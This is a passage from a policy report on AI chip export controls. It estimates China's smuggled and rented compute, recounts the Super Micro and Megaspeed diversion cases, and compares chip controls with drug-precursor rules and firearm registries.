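|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
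| Compute rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. A second analyst at ChinaTalk independently reached almost the same number by working from the needs of China's AI models.

The design of a rule greatly affects how much computing power China can import lawfully. In the year before October 2023, Chinese customers bought about 237,000 A800s and H800s, which were nearly as fast as the banned chips. After the rules tightened, they bought about 1.5 million of the much slower H20, which amount to 224,000 H100-equivalents. If those chips had been H100s, China would have gained nearly 1.3 million more H100-equivalents, about twice Epoch AI's central estimate of all smuggling.

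The real effect was probably smaller, because Nvidia might not have had that many H100s to spare and Chinese customers might have bought fewer of a more expensive chip. H100-equivalents also don't account for the H20's fast memory. Even so, limiting lawful sales to weaker chips probably denied China far more computing power than American agents have seized.

Rented compute is the hardest to estimate. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts it at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure comes from reports of particular rentals. The upper figure is all the compute that cloud companies had left to rent after supplying the leading American developers, and King thinks the true amount is much closer to the lower figure. Most of this renting was lawful before November 2026, so a smuggling crackdown would not have affected it.

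### Super Micro and the dummy servers

Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. The larger involves Super Micro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Prosecutors filed a sealed indictment in Manhattan against three men on 17 March 2026, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), and the court unsealed it two days later.

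The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers at their direction in 2024 and 2025. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent many of them to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

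Super Micro's own approval of the orders was the first check to fail. When its compliance staff wanted to know who would use the servers, the defendants and the buyer's executives allegedly gave them false documents naming the Southeast Asian company. Two of the three defendants worked for Super Micro, so insiders were allegedly helping to defeat its controls.

The second was an audit by Super Micro in August 2025. Prosecutors say the defendants used thousands of non-working dummy servers to stand in for machines that had already left. The $510 million of servers had gone to China about three months earlier, so even a perfect audit would have been too late to stop those shipments.

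The third was a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025. Beforehand, Sun and another broker allegedly loosened labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moved them onto the dummies. The warehouse's surveillance cameras filmed them. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit.

It is less clear that the dummies fooled the government. The Justice Department describes the staging only as an attempt to pass the inspection, and Epoch AI notes that BIS had stopped Super Micro's shipments to the buyer long before the charges became public. Allen's testimony cites an earlier, similar case, reported by The Information in December 2024, in which smugglers who had been warned of an inspection copied serial numbers from servers already in China onto other machines.

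Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists them as including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that he is due to be sentenced in September 2027. His plea does not prove the case against Liaw, who pleaded not guilty and was due to go on trial on 2 November 2026, or against Chang, who was still a fugitive.

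Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself. The company ended its contract with Sun and cut ties with the other two. Singapore is still scrutinizing Super Micro, and its Home Affairs Ministry complained on 13 November 2026 that the company had cooperated only to a limited extent. Super Micro replied that it had been responsive to Singapore and had cooperated fully with American and Taiwanese officials, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*. Tom's Hardware reports that the servers reached Alibaba through a company in Thailand. Alibaba denies receiving banned Nvidia hardware.

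### Megaspeed

The evidence against Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that grew out of a Chinese video-game business, is more circumstantial. Bloomberg, quoted by Epoch AI, found that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since 2023, while Nvidia's records of Megaspeed's sites showed equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage or at sites missing from Nvidia's records. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were smuggled. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with the law.

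The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). As Raj points out in *Explained*, the department did not blacklist Megaspeed then. It did so on 23 November 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to the company.

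On that day BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive goods subject to US export rules. Licence applications face a presumption of denial. The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* describes the other six as widely seen as Megaspeed's affiliates, but Eastland and Diaz, in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, report that one is a Singapore unit of Alibaba, which denied ever diverting restricted chips.

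BIS said it listed the companies because of a significant risk that they were "being or becoming involved" in diversion. That is much easier to establish than an offence, and the listing is not a finding of guilt. The Justice Department is leading a separate criminal investigation, and news accounts from late November mention no charges against Megaspeed.

Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the National Security Council, argued that Megaspeed's listing would have almost no effect because BIS had left out a designation that extends a listing to many foreign-made goods, such as Nvidia's chips from Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* answers this convincingly. A separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, and Megaspeed now faces a presumption of denial, while other Singapore companies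 get case-by-case review. The omission therefore matters mainly for weaker chips.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 amid scrutiny of his relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to him. American officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. NPR could not verify the claims, according to The Free Press Journal. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, on the day of the blacklisting, after President Trump had offered assurances about national security. Press reports describe a Justice Department inquiry into the relationship but no charge against him.

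Nvidia's board also set up a committee to oversee export-control compliance. Officials had relied on Nvidia for records of what Megaspeed bought, so any personal tie between the two companies would be a reason to check a supplier's records against another source.

### Who gets caught

The table sorts the main public cases since 2023 by the type of party involved. Many of the outcomes are only charges.

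| Target | Case | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | TSMC, over chips made for Huawei | Under investigation in 2025 | CNAS |
| Chip designer | Nvidia, over sales to Megaspeed | Records requested in 2025; no known charge | Qazinform |
| Server builder | Super Micro | Company not charged; three people charged, of whom one pleaded guilty | Tom's Hardware |
| Reseller | Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global | Both pleaded guilty in 2025 | Covering Katy News |
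| Reseller or broker | Fanyue Gong, over relabelled chips | Charged in 2025 | Covering Katy News |
| Technology company | Benlin Yuan, an executive in Virginia | Charged in 2025; company not known to be | Covering Katy News |
| Alleged intermediaries | Three people in Singapore, over $390 million of servers | Charged with fraud in 2025 | CNAS |
| Alleged smugglers | Nine people in Taiwan, over B300 chips | Indicted in 2026 | Tom's Hardware |
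| Cloud company | Megaspeed | Blacklisted; under criminal investigation | The Free Press Journal |
| End user | Chinese universities and research institutions | No known charge | C4ADS |

Hsu's case is typical of how far enforcement gets. His Texas company had been inactive for a decade when he began buying H100s and H200s in October 2024. Covering Katy News's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that he bought or tried to buy $160.8 million of chips from a supplier in North Carolina and misdescribed shipments on the paperwork. About $50 million of the chips reached China. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that agents stopped roughly another $100 million, and that more than $50 million of Hsu's funding came from companies and people tied to China. Prosecutors called his conviction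 the first in an AI diversion case. It came more than three years after the controls began.

The people caught were mostly intermediaries in places where police could arrest them. The final buyers in China are much harder to reach, and selling the restricted chips there is not a crime, according to Epoch AI. The large suppliers have also mostly avoided penalties. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia and server builders are not responsible for what happens after a distributor resells their chips unless they know the reseller plans to divert them.

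A foreign cloud company may have real data centres and customers, so it is harder to identify as a front than an inactive company with a vacant office. The government can blacklist it on suspicion, but by then it may have received most of its chips.

Public cases are also a biased sample, because they over-represent smugglers who moved enough goods to attract attention or who were careless. In New York Times reporting cited by Epoch AI, one Chinese dealer said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and orders of that size seldom lead to an indictment.

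### BIS's resources

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that has to catch smugglers, is small. CNAS put BIS's budget in 2025 at $191 million a year for all the goods it controls, not just AI chips, with about $55 million of that going to export control enforcement. CNAS estimated that smugglers made around $140 million in profit from three reported cases. The servers that Super Micro's buyer allegedly sent to China in a few weeks of 2025 were worth more than two and a half times the agency's annual budget.

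The White House requested $313 million for fiscal 2026 and $450 million for fiscal 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think even the larger sum would not fully close the gap, partly because the agency's technology is outdated. They also want accredited private auditors to do some of the inspections.

CNAS argues that extra funding could pay for itself, since several of the smuggling cases reported in 2024 could each have led to penalties above $200 million. That depends on the defendants being able to pay. A prosecutor described Hao Global as a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources", so fining a company like it would recover little.

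Some delays have causes other than a lack of money. The government had been investigating Megaspeed for two years before it blacklisted the company, even though an Entity List notice does not need a large staff. Officials may have waited to protect a criminal investigation, or for other reasons.

### Whether the controls restricted Chinese training

Chinese developers have said they were short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem was never money but the ban on advanced chips. Developers have a reason to complain about foreign restrictions, but Liang's account fits the behaviour of Chinese companies, which paid intermediaries, rented data centres abroad and bought large numbers of a chip that Nvidia had deliberately made slower.

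The evidence from prices is mixed. In one smuggling deal on Epoch AI's list, servers that cost about $50 million from the manufacturer sold for $103 million. A buyer would be unlikely to pay double if it could easily get the same chips elsewhere. But the Financial Times reported in September 2024, in an article cited by CNAS, that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. The shortage may have been worse for companies that needed a large new cluster than for those that wanted a few chips for a month.

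Most developers in China kept using American chips. Of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 for which CNAS had hardware information, only two were trained on Chinese chips. DeepSeek reported training V3, one of China's best-known models, on 2,048 H800s, a type of chip whose export was allowed by a gap in the first version of the rules.

Other companies took their data to chips abroad. Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to train models in data centres there and bring them home. Malaysia's government said it was verifying the reports. ChinaTalk doubts that rented compute abroad is much use for large training runs because of the delay in communicating with China. That seems too pessimistic for a single large cluster, where the important delays are between chips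 in the same building and a few extra milliseconds would barely affect a developer monitoring the run from China.

Smuggled chips are probably less useful for large training runs than their total suggests, partly because many went to buyers in small lots. Together, 660,000 H100-equivalents would make 33 clusters of 20,000, each able to perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 15 days, but a company with 300 H100s would need about 2.7 years for the same run. ChinaTalk adds that Nvidia would not repair smuggled chips, and it is uncertain how well others can.

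Chinese chips could eventually replace imported ones. TrendForce (2026) expects Chinese designers to capture nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026 and considers it highly uncertain whether Nvidia's H200 will be successfully imported. That market is small, though, since King estimates that China will own less than 5% as much computing power as America in 2026.

The main obstacle to making more Chinese AI chips is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to use only Chinese-made memory, the total computing power of its chip output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11%. Epoch AI also judges that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, so most developers will prefer to train on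 Western chips when they can get them.

### What a lag can and cannot show

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Supporters of the controls can point out that China never caught up in that period, while critics can answer that seven months is a short delay for such a large effort.

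The lag alone supports neither conclusion, because measuring the effect of the controls requires knowing how far behind Chinese developers would have been without them. American companies already had a head start, more capital and much larger cloud businesses before October 2022. If the gap would have been six months anyway, the controls added one month. If Chinese developers would otherwise have caught up, the controls may account for all seven months.

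A developer can also be seriously short of chips and still trail the leader by only a few months. Because algorithms improve about threefold a year, a developer seven months behind needs only about half as much computation as the leader did to reach the same level. It can also learn from the leader's published research and train on the outputs of its models. Chinese developers might therefore keep pace in the quality of their best model but have too few chips to run it for many users or try many experiments.

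China's own policy further complicates the comparison. Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, but Beijing then restricted imports of the chip, so some of the later shortage was China's choice. American controls on chipmaking equipment, which are separate from those on finished chips, also help explain why Chinese factories could not make up the shortfall.

The strongest evidence that export controls had an effect is the amount of computing power Chinese companies could obtain. They received slower chips than they would have bought, paid large premiums for some of the faster ones, and own far less computing power than American companies. It is unknown whether this prevented any particular training run, because developers seldom announce models they were unable to train.

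### Domestic developers and small groups

Export controls do not restrict American developers at home, so a government worried about dangerous training by anyone will find almost no successes or failures in the record to learn from. The absence of an enforcement case against a large domestic training run is therefore not evidence of whether officials could find or stop one.

The standard of success would also be stricter. Smuggling on the scale of Epoch AI's central estimate, about 3% of the world's AI compute, could leave most of America's lead intact and still supply enough chips for many GPT-4-scale training runs.

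Small groups can get chips even more easily. Hsu's first sale was worth $10.8 million, enough to buy about 350 H100s at the 2025 price, which is more than 20 times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. He had a dormant company and a vacant office suite with a false address. He would not have needed an export licence to set up the chips in Texas and train a dangerous model on them.

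## What controls on drug ingredients and firearms show

Governments have little experience licensing or registering AI chips, but they have tried both kinds of control on other goods. American drug law puts duties on companies that sell the chemicals used to make methamphetamine, cocaine and heroin, and several states require owners of certain rifles to register them. These rules apply to everyone in the country regardless of nationality, so they are closer to a general limit on dangerous training than export controls are.

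### Two suppliers in 1995

Small illegal laboratories can make methamphetamine, a stimulant, from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also ingredients in cold medicines. Producing these two chemicals takes a large industrial plant, so the laboratories get them from the legal trade.

A 1993 federal law required distributors of ephedrine tablets to keep records of their sales and let the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) refuse or revoke a distributor's registration without proving criminal intent. In May 1995 the DEA shut down two suppliers that appear to have provided more than half of the ingredients going to illegal laboratories.

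Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, compared the methamphetamine market before and after.

| Measure | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Complete within four months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Nearly complete within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions involving amphetamines | Fell 50% | Nearly complete within 18 months |
| Admissions for drug treatment | Fell 35% | Nearly complete within 18 months |
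| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Nearly complete within 18 months |

They found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

A before-and-after comparison can mistake an unrelated trend for the effect of a policy. That is unlikely here because the change was so sudden and large. Hospital admissions involving cocaine and heroin also did not change, according to a review of the field by Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*

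The effect faded because drug makers found other sources. The DEA's *Combination Ephedrine and Pseudoephedrine Drug Products Are Being Seized* reports that their choice of ingredients changed dramatically soon after the record-keeping duty for ephedrine tablets began in April 1994. Pollack, in *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War*, thinks suppliers have too many ways to adapt.

Between 1988 and 2000, Congress passed four laws to control ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. Each time, illegal drug makers switched to products the law had missed, according to *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013). The 1988 law covered both chemicals as powder but not as tablets. The 1993 law covered ephedrine tablets. The 1996 law covered larger sales of medicines that contained either chemical, but exempted blister packs. The 2000 law lowered the limit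 on sales and again exempted blister packs.

Nvidia responded to American chip rules in a similar way, though legally, by designing the A800 and later the H20 to fall just outside them. But a gap in a chip rule can leave the buyer with a worse product. The H20 has only about 15% of the H100's total processing performance, whereas methamphetamine made from cold tablets is the same drug as methamphetamine made from powder.

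### Wholesalers' records and pharmacy counters

Giommoni and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of 37 interventions against drug ingredients and judged 14 of them effective. Rules for wholesalers worked more often than rules for retail sales, with five of ten succeeding compared with seven of 25. Closing companies that had diverted chemicals worked in both cases studied.

| Intervention | Main effects | How long they lasted |
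|---|---|---|
| Wholesalers' records, US, 1989 | Heroin price up 93%; cocaine price up 36% | Two to five years for heroin; one to two for cocaine |
| Control of sodium permanganate, US, 2006 | Cocaine price up 100%; share of people using cocaine in the past year down 32% | At least seven years |
| Closure of a drug company, Mexico, 2007 | Methamphetamine treatment admissions down 56% in Mexico and 48% in Texas | Until 2008 |
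| Retail limits, US states, 2004–2006 | Methamphetamine laboratories down 36%; no change found in use | – |

The 1989 rule is the closest to a simple duty on sellers. It required wholesalers to record their sales of listed chemicals and let police examine the records. Giommoni and colleagues caution that the studies treat each law as a single action and say little about enforcement. It is therefore unclear whether the records, the inspections or the fear of losing business mattered most.

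The review also counts the 1993 law, which it dates to 1995, and the closures of May 1995 as separate successes. Studies of the two were probably measuring the same event, since they report almost the same fall in California's hospital admissions (48% and 50%) and arrests (51% and 50%).

Cocaine can be made with sodium permanganate instead of potassium permanganate, which the United States had controlled since 1989. American production and exports of sodium permanganate rose sharply in the early 2000s. The 2006 rule controlled it too, which may explain why the rule's effect lasted so long. The result still needs confirmation from other countries that get their cocaine from South America, because they should have had a similar shortage.

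Rules for pharmacies achieved much less. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states limited how much cold medicine a customer could buy. Most also required identification, and 24 made shops keep a logbook of buyers. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg compared states that had already imposed limits with those that had not yet done so, and estimate that the laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36% and domestic production by about 25%. Small laboratories closed more often than large ones.

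However, Dobkin and colleagues found no change in drug-related arrests or in positive drug tests among workers and hospital patients, and no increase in the purity-adjusted price. Imports of the drug from Mexico had risen at about the same time, so users could probably buy those instead.

A later study by Freylejer and Orr, which the review covers, reached a slightly different result. It found that the controls more than doubled the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States and that prices rose by 30–55%. Without the extra imports from Mexico, the effect on prices would have been several times larger.

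Over the longer term, Mexican supply more than made up the loss. *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization* cites DEA figures showing that the price of a pure gram fell from $152 in 2007 to $66 in 2015, while average purity rose from 56% to 92%.

The limits on cold medicine closed many small methamphetamine laboratories, but imports kept the drug from becoming scarce. The nearest equivalent to those imports in AI is a trained model that anyone can download. A limit on small clusters could fail in the same way if small groups started from these models.

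### Registers of rifles

American states that ban semiautomatic "assault weapons" often let existing owners keep theirs if they register them. The Trace's *Why the Low Turnout for New York's Assault Weapons Registry* (2015) gives registration figures for three states. Figures for Illinois come from the Chicago Sun-Times' *Most owners of assault-style weapons in Illinois appear not to have registered* and The Center Square's *Illinois' gun ban registry compliance low 'no matter how you slice it'*.

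| State | Weapons registered | Estimated total | Share registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, by the 1990 deadline | About 7,000 | 300,000 | 2% |
| New York, by June 2015 | 44,485 | Up to 1 million | 4% |
| Connecticut, after a 2013 law | More than 50,000 | Up to 400,000 | 13% |
| Illinois, by the end of 2023 | Nearly 69,000 | Unknown | 4–8% of owners |

The estimated totals are weak evidence because they come from groups with an interest in making the laws look like failures. New York's comes from a gun industry trade association, and the Illinois percentages come from a group of gun dealers. But the estimates would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion. Half of New York's weapons would be on the register only if the true total were about 89,000, less than a tenth of the industry's figure.

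Owners had several reasons not to register. In GBH's *Flouting the Law, Some New Yorkers Won't Register Guns* (2015), some owners said they saw no need to. Critics of the New York law feared the state would later use the register to confiscate weapons. In Illinois, the state police opened the online register only in October 2023, less than three months before the deadline. The Illinois law set no penalty for registering late, and local police and prosecutors could decide how strictly to enforce it. Becker's model of deterrence would predict few registrations under those conditions, even from owners with no objection in principle.

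Illinois also discouraged late registration, because an owner who registered after the deadline would be admitting to having held an illegal weapon. "I personally wouldn't do it," one gun dealer told the Chicago Sun-Times. A chip register with a fixed deadline would create the same problem unless it came with an amnesty.

Canada's experience shows the political risk of an expensive register. A 1995 law required owners to register ordinary rifles and shotguns, known as long guns. The government expected fees to cover all but about C$2 million of the cost. In 2002 the Auditor General reported that the firearms programme, which also licensed gun owners, would cost more than C$1 billion by 2005. Parliament abolished the long-gun register in 2012 and ordered the government to destroy the records.

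Courts and officials can weaken American gun registers too. A 2023 federal rule required owners of pistols with stabilising braces, which let them fire the gun like a rifle, to register the guns or destroy the braces. NPR's *Gun rights groups see 'golden age' under Trump administration* (2026) reports that courts blocked the rule. *Justice Department eases federal registration requirements for silencers, short-barreled rifles* (Williams, 2026) reports that the department said in October 2026 it would stop broadly enforcing federal registration of those items.

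Eleven states now ban assault weapons, according to Li (2026) in *Leave Assault Weapons to the States?*, but these bans may be struck down. Miller (2026), in *Where can you own an assault weapon?*, reported on 3 December that the Supreme Court was considering whether such bans violate the constitutional right to bear arms. There is no comparable right to own chips, so courts would probably be less likely to strike down a chip register.

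The gun registers also came with bans on new sales, which made the fear of confiscation more reasonable. A government that only wanted to know who held AI chips could promise to leave them where they were, and might get better compliance. It could not make that promise under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would require owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents to move the chips into monitored facilities.

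### Where AI chips differ

The supply of AI chips is even more concentrated than the supply of drug ingredients the DEA disrupted in 1995. Rivals would also need much longer to replace Nvidia or TSMC than drug makers needed to find another source of ephedrine, so the effects of restricting chip suppliers should last longer.

Few companies could make ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, but that did not stop people from evading the drug controls, because thousands of pharmacies sold medicines that contained them. Chips are also legal for most buyers, and each lawful sale gives smugglers another possible source. The DEA succeeded by identifying two distributors that supplied much of the illegal trade. For chips, the comparable targets are resellers and cloud companies more than Nvidia itself. Megaspeed would be one such target if the suspicions about it are correct.

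Cutting off supply takes longer to reduce what a chip buyer can do than what a drug laboratory can make, because chips keep working after sales stop. A laboratory uses up its ephedrine and has to buy more, which helps to explain why the 1995 closures had such a rapid effect. If every route for buying or smuggling chips into China had closed at the end of 2025, and its own factories had stopped too, Chinese companies would still have owned about 1.8 million H100-equivalents by ChinaTalk's estimates.

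A developer that can't buy new chips falls behind its competitors. At the growth rate Rahman uses, a given budget buys nearly five times as much computing power after five years. Blocking sales of new chips therefore helps deny compute to a rival state, but it does less to prevent a particular dangerous capability, because better algorithms let old chips achieve more each year. A small group could also get cheap compute from chips that a leading company sells off as obsolete.

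The short useful life of chips would make a register easier to complete. Rifles can work for decades, so a register that covered only new sales would miss most of them for a long time. If companies retired their chips after about five years, a register that recorded new chips at the factory would cover nearly all the chips in use within that time, without relying on existing owners to come forward. Until then, it would have the same weakness as the gun registers.

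A rifle fits in a cupboard and leaves no trace in storage. A cluster of 1,000 H100s is far larger and more expensive, and it usually leaves invoices, loan documents, a large electricity contract and orders for fast networking equipment. Officials can compare these records with the register, which should make large omissions much easier to find.

The advantage largely disappears at low thresholds. A threshold of 16 H100s could apply to as many as 290,000 owners, by the rough upper limit given earlier. New York's register had fewer than 24,000 owners and was still far from complete. The firearms evidence is therefore a serious reason to doubt that a register of small clusters would be complete, but it is much less relevant to one limited to large data centres.

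High prices help investigators follow the money, but they also give intermediaries more reason to risk smuggling. In one of the deals described earlier, servers sold for about double their original price, and the chips in such a deal are few enough to move by air.

Large companies are likely to register much more reliably than individual gun owners do. Microsoft, for example, has auditors, shareholders and compliance staff, and it could lose far more from a false declaration than it would save by making one. Large companies also have more influence over the law. The gun industry fought state registers, and chip companies have already lobbied against tracking requirements.

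A state that wants chips is much harder to stop than a methamphetamine maker, because it can subsidise domestic factories for years, buy through companies in several countries and refuse to extradite the people involved. The buyers in the drug studies lacked those powers, yet they restored the methamphetamine supply within 18 months. That is a reason to expect states to adapt too, but it doesn't show how long they would take, because replacing an advanced chip industry is harder than switching chemicals.

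Officials could tell that the drug controls were losing their effect because prices, purity and hospital admissions changed within months. Black-market prices and rental rates for chips are useful signs of scarcity, but there is no measure comparable to hospital admissions for how many dangerous training runs have taken place. A control on chips could therefore lose much of its effect before anyone noticed.

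Chip controls may also need a different success rate from drug controls. Hospital admissions fell temporarily after the 1995 closures, which spared many people serious harm even though the drug market recovered. A partial, temporary shortage of chips can likewise help to slow a rival state, but it is not enough if a single training run could cause a catastrophe.

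## Matching the control to the concentration of supply

When the DEA closed two suppliers of ephedrine in 1995, methamphetamine became scarce until drug makers found other sources. The effectiveness of chip controls also depends on how many suppliers a government has to deal with and how long buyers would need to find or build another.

### Why few suppliers make control easier

Officials have fewer companies to watch when there are fewer suppliers. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* covers five companies, which together shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the fourth quarter of 2025. Nvidia supplied 65.5% of that, and every company on the list except Huawei is American. A duty on the four American companies would therefore cover most new AI chips, while one on everyone who holds more than 16 H100-equivalents could apply to many thousands of owners.

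Suppliers also already keep useful records. Nvidia has to track orders, deliveries and warranty claims to run its business, so a regulator can ask for copies instead of building a new system. According to Epoch AI, five companies provided about half of Nvidia's revenue from its flagship AI chips, so five customer files would cover that half. Investigators could spend most of their time on the remaining sales, where the buyers are more likely to be smugglers.

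A buyer has a lot to lose if it has no other supplier. A data centre that breaks the November 2026 rule on rented compute could face fines, criminal charges or a place on a US trade blacklist, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. The blacklist is a serious threat because the data centre will want Nvidia's next chips too. If Huawei could sell it comparable chips in the same quantity, the threat would be much weaker.

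### What concentration costs

A dominant supplier can put pressure on its regulator. Nvidia lobbied against the rule on rented compute, arguing that it would backfire on the United States, according to a Gizmodo report cited in The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). The government issued the rule anyway, four days after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive. It is hard to know whether the rule would have appeared then without the scandal at Nvidia. President Trump later helped to reinstate Huang over the objections of lawmakers from both parties. A government that takes such an interest in who a company's chief executive is may be reluctant to punish the company.

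Suppliers also have a financial reason not to look too closely at their customers. The Tech Portal reports that Megaspeed, which denies diverting chips to China, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's chips in two years. There is no public proof that Nvidia ignored evidence of diversion, but officials who rely on a supplier to report its own customers must account for this incentive. The incentive is weaker when chips are scarce, because the supplier can sell the same chips to someone else.

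With few suppliers, a single failure can affect the whole system. If Nvidia's sales records are wrong, officials may have no other account of where most chips went. A war or earthquake in Taiwan could cut off lawful buyers along with unlawful ones. The regulator can fail too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, one of the largest cases of suspected diversion. According to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*, Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

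Sastry and colleagues also note a political drawback, the centralisation of power. A government that controls a handful of suppliers can influence who builds advanced AI anywhere in the world, and it could use that power to help its friends. They recommend legal safeguards, regular reviews of which technologies need control, and restrictions before any harm occurs only where the risks justify them.

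### Where in the supply chain to act

A regulator can look beyond the stage where the sale takes place and act at one with few companies and no quick substitute. The times in this table are rough judgements.

| Stage | Concentration | Time to build a substitute | Best use of a control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | One maker of EUV machines | Decades | Limiting a rival's chip production | Takes years to have its full effect |
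| Foundry | One company makes most advanced chips | Many years | Counting new chips, whoever designed them | China's SMIC is outside American control |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three makers | Several years | Limiting a rival's chip production | A Chinese maker could join them |
| Chip design | Nvidia has about two-thirds of supply | A few years | Identifying the first buyer | The designer may lose track after a resale |
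| Resale | Many small companies | Weeks | Tracing particular chips | A new company can replace a closed one |
| Cloud | Five companies own most capacity | Months, with access to chips | Identifying users and cutting them off | Some developers own their chips |

Lithography is the most concentrated stage and the hardest to replace. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, has acknowledged that Chinese factories still cannot use EUV machines and rely on older deep-ultraviolet ones, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. But the only maker of EUV machines is Dutch, so the United States needs the Netherlands to cooperate. Bills in the Senate would compel allies, including the Netherlands and Japan, to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. A lithography control also has no effect on machines already delivered, and it does not show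 officials who is training what.

The United States added high-bandwidth memory to its export controls in December 2024 and gave exporters eight new red flags to watch for, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. This memory is a good target for controls because Chinese chip designers are short of it, but that may change. CXMT, China's leading memory maker, reported revenue of 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion) for the third quarter of 2026, about seven times as much as a year earlier, according to Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026). That gives the company plenty of money to try to make high-bandwidth memory, but it doesn't show that it can, because a worldwide shortage had raised prices for ordinary memory.

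Counting only who owns the chips makes cloud computing look more concentrated than it is, because a new cloud company needs only chips, a building and electricity, not a scientific breakthrough. A control on cloud providers therefore works best when the same government also controls chip sales and can withhold chips from a provider that breaks the rules.

Controls at the cloud stage have the advantage of letting officials treat customers differently. A cloud provider can serve a Chinese hospital and refuse a Chinese weapons laboratory, whereas an embargo on lithography machines affects both. Providers can also get some idea of what customers are doing. Ansari reports that software trained on data from a shared supercomputer used signs such as power use and network traffic to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested the software on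 customers who disguise their work.

The best stage to control therefore depends on the aim. To keep a rival state behind, a government gets the most from controlling lithography, foundries and memory. To prevent dangerous training by anyone, it could count chips at the foundry and then learn from cloud providers and chip owners how the chips are used.

### A model of leakage and rival supply

A simple model shows how the value of each kind of control changes as supply spreads. Suppose a government controls makers that supply a share *s* of the world's new AI chips. A fraction *l* of those chips leaks to unlicensed buyers, who can also get a fraction *a* of the chips from all other makers. Then:

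share of supply that unlicensed buyers can get = *s* × *l* + *a* × (1 − *s*)

Let *l* be 3% and *a* be one half. If the covered makers supply 90% of chips, 2.7% of world supply leaks from them and another 5% comes from rival makers, for a total of 7.7%. If they supply only 60%, the leak falls to 1.8% but rivals provide 20%, for a total of 21.8%.

The government could try to halve the leakage through better checks on suppliers. Or it could stop 30% of unlicensed use by penalising users.

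| | Covered makers supply 90% | Covered makers supply 60% |
|---|---|---|
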